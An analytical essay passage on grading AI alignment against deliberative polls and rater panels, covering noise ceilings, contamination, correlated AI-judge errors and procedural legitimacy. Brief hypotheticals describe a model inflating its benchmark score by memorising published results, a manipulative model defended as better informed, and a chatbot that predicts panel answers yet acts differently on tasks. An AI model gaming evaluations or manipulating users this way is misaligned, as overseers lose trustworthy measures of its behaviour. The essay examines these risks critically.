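A developer with several runs of a poll, and so a good estimate of its noise ceiling, could make a stronger claim. If a model's score reached the ceiling, the developer might say that the model was as aligned as the process could certify. That argument has four premises:

1. The average result of the process is the right standard.
2. Variation between runs is error.
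3. The estimated ceiling covers every source of variation.
4. Agreement on the tested questions carries over to other questions.

A model's score can be at the ceiling even when one of these is false.

### The average as the standard

People who disagree about the right answer may still accept the process, and its average result is less affected by chance than the result of a single run. These are good reasons to prefer the average to any single run, but not to think that the average is correct.

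Repeating a panel tests its reliability but not its validity. If every doctor in a country learned the dose of a drug from the same textbook, and the textbook misprinted it, every panel of doctors would recommend the same wrong dose. The reliability and the noise ceiling would both be 1. A model that repeated the misprint would get a perfect score, while a model that gave the correct dose would lose marks.

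The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose right answers exist, a process's average verdicts correlate with them at 0.9, and the process has a reliability of 0.64. The expected score would be 0.80, the ceiling, for a model that matched the average verdicts, but only 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 for a model that gave all the right answers.

Real raters can be almost as consistent as the imaginary doctors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. The paper reasonably infers that noise among the raters can't explain much of their disagreement with AI judges. But the raters could also agree this closely if all nine shared a mistake.

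Deliberative polls have several features that could bias the results of every run in the same direction. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, note that people who attend typically know more about politics than those who decline, and that knowledgeable participants speak far more than others. They also call the process of writing briefing materials "woefully opaque".

A defender of the first premise can reply that nobody can call a process wrong without a second standard. Medicine has one, which is whether patients recover. If the question is whether a chatbot should tell offensive jokes, there may be no standard beyond what informed people conclude. The reply is persuasive for pure questions of value, but many policy questions also depend on facts. For example, whether somebody supports a carbon tax may depend on what they think it would cost.

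Suppose a poll's booklet put the cost of a policy at $10 billion, and support rose by 0.5 points. Better studies later put the cost at $40 billion. A model that tells users about the new studies lowers support by 0.4 points, and it would score worse on DeliberationBench as a result. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, and that punishing it for this would be "problematic". They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and worry most about those that would benefit the company that made the model.

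The developer of a manipulative model could also use this concession, by claiming that the model was better informed than the public. One way to check would be to repeat the poll with the model's information added to the briefing, after independent experts had verified it. If participants then moved toward the model's position, the first poll was probably out of date. If they didn't, the developer would need another explanation for the disagreement.

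### Variation as error

A rule for chatbots isn't justified just because the expert who favoured it was more eloquent that day. If a different expert would have reversed the result, it seems natural to treat the difference as error and average it out.

Some runs of a human reference process may differ because a question has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose four citizens' juries consider a chatbot for teenagers. Two recommend checking users' ages and allowing frank answers about drugs. The other two recommend blocking those answers and not checking ages. The juries are evenly split on each question, so a model that treated the questions separately could recommend frank answers without age checks, which none of the juries recommended.

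The organisers could solve this by grading whole packages of recommendations instead of separate questions. A good model would then predict that each package has a 50% chance of winning. But this gives up the second premise, because the model should now also predict the variation between juries.

Where the variation really is error, a good model shouldn't reproduce it. A model that has seen the published results may do so anyway, and it doesn't need to memorise them perfectly to gain an unfair advantage. Take the running example, with a reliability of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.80:

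| Model | Expected score on the published run | Expected score on a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model that has not seen the results | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mediocre model that has not seen the results | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mediocre model whose answers are 40% memorised results | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Model that repeats the published results | 1.00 | 0.64 |

(The third row assumes that the model's own answers vary as much as the stable results do.)

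The third model scores exactly at the ceiling, so its score does not raise the suspicion that one far above the ceiling would. The new run shows that the model was copying, but also that it learned something real from the published results, since its score is still well above 0.40.

The obvious safeguard is to grade models on results they can't have seen, but this is difficult. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to test legal reasoning, but about half of the cases could have fallen within the model's training period. A second run would be safer, as long as it stays private and nobody uses it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model.

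### What the ceiling covers

If each run uses new participants, moderators, experts and booklets, the spread of the results will reflect everything that varied, including influences nobody thought of. This makes the third premise reasonable for a well-designed series, but most estimates come from runs that differ much less from one another.

When an estimate of the ceiling leaves out a source of variation, reaching that ceiling can be a warning sign. In the earlier example, where every run used the same booklet, the ceiling appeared to be 0.89 but was only 0.80 for predicting the average over all suitable booklets. A model that knew this average perfectly would therefore seem to fall short. To reach 0.89, a model would have to share the booklet's slant or have seen the results.

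Some missing sources of variation are easy to add. O'Flynn and Sood point out that the same participants would produce different results if chance had put them in different discussion groups. They suggest modelling how a group's composition affects its members and then simulating every possible assignment. Differences in who attends are harder to simulate. In the polls O'Flynn and Sood examined, the share of invited people who took part ranged from about 4% in Argentina to nearly 92% in a local poll in China.

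A developer can always defend the premise by narrowing the claim to say that the AI is as aligned as can be shown by polls that use this booklet. That may be true, and it might be enough if the booklet is a government's official guide to the issue, but users who care about the underlying question would need more.

### Questions outside the test

Researchers choose a benchmark's questions from those the reference process has already considered, not at random from all the questions that matter, so the score may not apply to the rest. People will ask chatbots about problems that no poll has covered, including some that did not exist when the polls took place.

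A high average can also hide a few serious mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a ceiling of 95%. A model that is perfect except for ten dangerous errors on settled questions would score about 94% on average. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so its score could easily match a perfect model's.

Agreement on one measure of a process may not extend to another measure of the same process. Conversations with AI models shifted average opinion in broadly the same direction as DeliberationBench's polls, but Hewitt and colleagues found that only the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points out of 10 on average.

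Raina and colleagues found a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. They used three prompts to have GPT-5.4 predict whether the court had found a violation of freedom of expression and explain its reasoning. Three law students rated the explanations on 22 cases. The model matched 77% to 82% of the court's verdicts, but always answering "violation" would have matched 77%. The rated quality of its reasoning barely correlated with whether its prediction was right (0.08). With only 60 such ratings, a correlation of up to about 0.3 is still plausible. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model reasons like a court because it reaches the same verdicts.

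Developers can strengthen the fourth premise by testing topics not used in training and by scoring the most dangerous questions separately. They should also check the model's actions, because a chatbot might predict a panel's answers accurately and still act differently when somebody gives it a task.

### Are evaluations with low ceilings worthless?

Some people might instead dismiss any evaluation with a low ceiling, arguing that if a perfect model can reach a correlation of only 0.50, the results are mostly noise and can't be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.

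This is true of individual questions, but not necessarily of a whole test. Suppose the ceiling is 0.50, so the reliability is 0.25. Model A predicts the stable results perfectly, while model B's predictions correlate with them at 0.5. Their expected scores are 0.50 and 0.25. If the noise on different questions is independent, the standard error of the gap between them is at most about 0.17 with 50 questions, so B could score higher by chance. With 500 questions it is about 0.05, and the gap would be obvious. Distinguishing A from an almost perfect model would be much harder.

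Averaging more runs can also raise the ceiling. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 13 runs would raise it from 0.50 to 0.90. That many runs is affordable with individual raters but usually impractical with deliberative polls. Averaging also assumes that there is a stable result to find. The next table shows four patterns that repeated runs might produce when people consider whether a chatbot should refuse a particular request.

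| Share favouring refusal | What averaging more runs gives | What researchers can grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered around 62% | About 62%, with a stable majority | The share or the majority verdict |
| Scattered around 50% | About 50%, with no stable majority | The share only |
| Near 20% in half the runs and 80% in the rest | About 50%, which no run ever finds | The probability of each outcome |
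| Near 40% now and 70% in ten years | A mixture of old and new opinion | Runs from the same period |

The third pattern could arise if participants tend to follow whichever side takes an early lead. A model that predicted 50% would match the average perfectly but miss every run by 30 points. No number of extra runs would produce a stable verdict. But the organisers would have learned that the process doesn't settle this question, and a developer could then avoid presenting either answer as the public's considered view.

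Sometimes the ceiling is low because the ratings vary little. The three law students' ratings of how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned were within one point of each other 87% of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. Nearly all the ratings were high, so they would often match by chance. Ratings like these are poor at ranking the explanations, but they can still show that most of the explanations were fairly good.

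### Agreeing with the consensus better than any person

A model can be far from the ceiling and still match the average human opinion better than any individual does. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate the appropriateness of behaviours such as laughing at a job interview from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 of the 555 situations, and each situation received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5 then estimated each situation's average rating. Its mean error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 people.

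A model can predict a group's average rating more closely than any member's own rating matches it, even when no member gave the rating the model predicts. Suppose half of a group gives a joke at a funeral 1 point and the other half gives it 9. The average is 5, so a model that predicts 5 is exactly right, while every person's rating is 4 points off.

The tasks also differed, because people gave their own ratings while GPT-4.5 had to predict the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of what society thinks. That is plausible for social norms, but it would be a poor description of someone's views on abortion. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as Strimling and colleagues suggest.

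GPT-4.5 could also have been much more accurate. The typical standard error of the human averages was 0.32 points, so sampling error alone would put even a perfect model off by about 0.26 points. Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes were much larger than noise could explain. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture.

Three newer models tended to make errors in the same direction as GPT-4.5 and as each other, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. Researchers who took agreement between the models as evidence of correctness would sometimes have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

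### AI judges that agree with each other

Developers increasingly use several AI models to judge another model's outputs, and treat agreement between the judges as a sign of quality. The imaginary doctors had the same problem, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges' errors coincided. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they estimate the amount of independent evidence as:

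equivalent number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The ten main judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the researchers counted every vote as independent.

More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate on one set of questions. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three strong models was still slightly more accurate (93.3%, against 91.5% for the mixed group).

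*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Its data can't show whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or something else.

Correlated errors matter most where nobody can check the answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. One of its three scales, task quality, measured whether an answer met requirements that a rater could verify, while the other two were more subjective.

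| | Two people | Two AI judges | One judge and one person | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Made-up information | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The last column is a new calculation. It treats the people and the judges as two groups of raters and applies the correction Wong and colleagues used for raters in different cities. On acceptable language, the judges agreed with each other as much as the people did, but their shared opinion was quite different from the people's.

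Using more judges helps only up to a point. On acceptable language, the average of five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the average of two people. A third person reached 0.43, and a perfect model would reach about 0.73. On task quality, the five judges reached about 0.63, above the third person's 0.55 but below the ceiling of 0.80. These figures are converted from the published angles and agreement levels. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would match the third person on either subjective scale.

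They also show how an unequal comparison can make a judge look superhuman. On task quality, a judge's correlation with one person was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two people, but its correlation with the average of three people was 0.52.

The same caution applies to studies that criticise AI judges. Raina and colleagues found that three AI judges agreed with each other on the thoroughness of legal reasoning much more than the law students did (0.41 against 0.09), but the judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. They conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. However, agreement of 0.09 between individual students implies a noise ceiling of only about 0.48 for the average of three students. The best judge's corrected correlation would then be about 0.7, which is not a close match but is much better than the uncorrected 0.33. The estimate is rough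 because there were few cases and the ratings hardly varied.

AI judges can agree closely with experts on suitable tasks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether scientific work met specific criteria. Its kappa with the combined verdict of five experts was 0.82, compared with 0.87 among the experts. This is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that AI judges agree more with people when the criteria are easy to verify. Human labels were needed to establish the result, because agreement among AI judges could not have shown that they agreed with experts.

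### Binding decisions and measurements

Another defence of a single run is that its result can be binding whatever other runs would find. A conviction after a fair trial stands even if another jury might have acquitted. The winner of a close election takes office even if better weather might have changed the result. Similarly, a company that has promised to follow a citizens' jury could say that the result binds it because the jury took place and followed the rules.

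Philosophers disagree about why procedures have this force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some look to how people make a decision, while others also look to the quality of the result. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives examples of two kinds of procedure. A trial has a right answer independent of the procedure, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and even a careful trial can get it wrong. A series of fair bets has no such answer, and whatever distribution of money results is fair because fair bets produced it.

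If deliberation resembles fair betting, a rerun with a different result doesn't show that the first result was mistaken. But Rawls adds that a procedure of this kind "must actually be carried out". Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. Similarly, even if an AI system perfectly predicted a deliberative poll that nobody held, its prediction would not have the authority of a real poll.

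Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares democratic decisions to trials. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to convict the guilty and free the innocent. If courts decided cases at random, people would have little reason to respect the verdicts. His earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, points out that tossing a coin is perfectly fair, so fairness alone can't explain why we prefer voting.

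The essay also considers letting one randomly chosen citizen make each decision. This is fair because everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, but it would be such a noisy reference process that it would be almost useless for grading AI. If 55% of citizens favoured a policy, two runs would agree only about half the time.

On Estlund's view, repeated runs matter for legitimacy as well as measurement. If right answers exist, one run's results can't be expected to correlate with them at more than √r, for the same reason that a perfect model can't exceed the ceiling. For a process with a reliability of 0.10, that limit is about 0.32, which would weaken its claim to find good answers. High reliability would remove this objection, but it would not prove that the process was any good, as the misprinted textbook shows.

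Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, rejects the idea that legitimacy depends on an independent standard for good outcomes. In her account, a democratic decision is legitimate if the process was politically and epistemically fair. On this view, noise in the results of a properly conducted poll would be no objection to it. But judging a chatbot by whether its users end up with the same opinions as a poll's participants would also be hard to justify, because what matters is how people reach their opinions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts in opinion may come from very different processes.

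On any of these accounts, developers still need to measure noise when they use a result to grade a model. A binding decision settles what people should do about the question the jury considered, but a grade is a claim about the model. Developers usually want that claim to hold for future questions, other models and the informed public in general. If another jury would have reversed the grade, the first jury's authority doesn't make the claim any more accurate.

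People can accept a decision as binding without thinking it correct. As Estlund notes, people who lose a vote can obey the law and still believe it is mistaken. Likewise, a company could keep its promise to follow a jury's recommendations for its chatbot and still convene a second jury before using the first jury's verdicts to rank other models.
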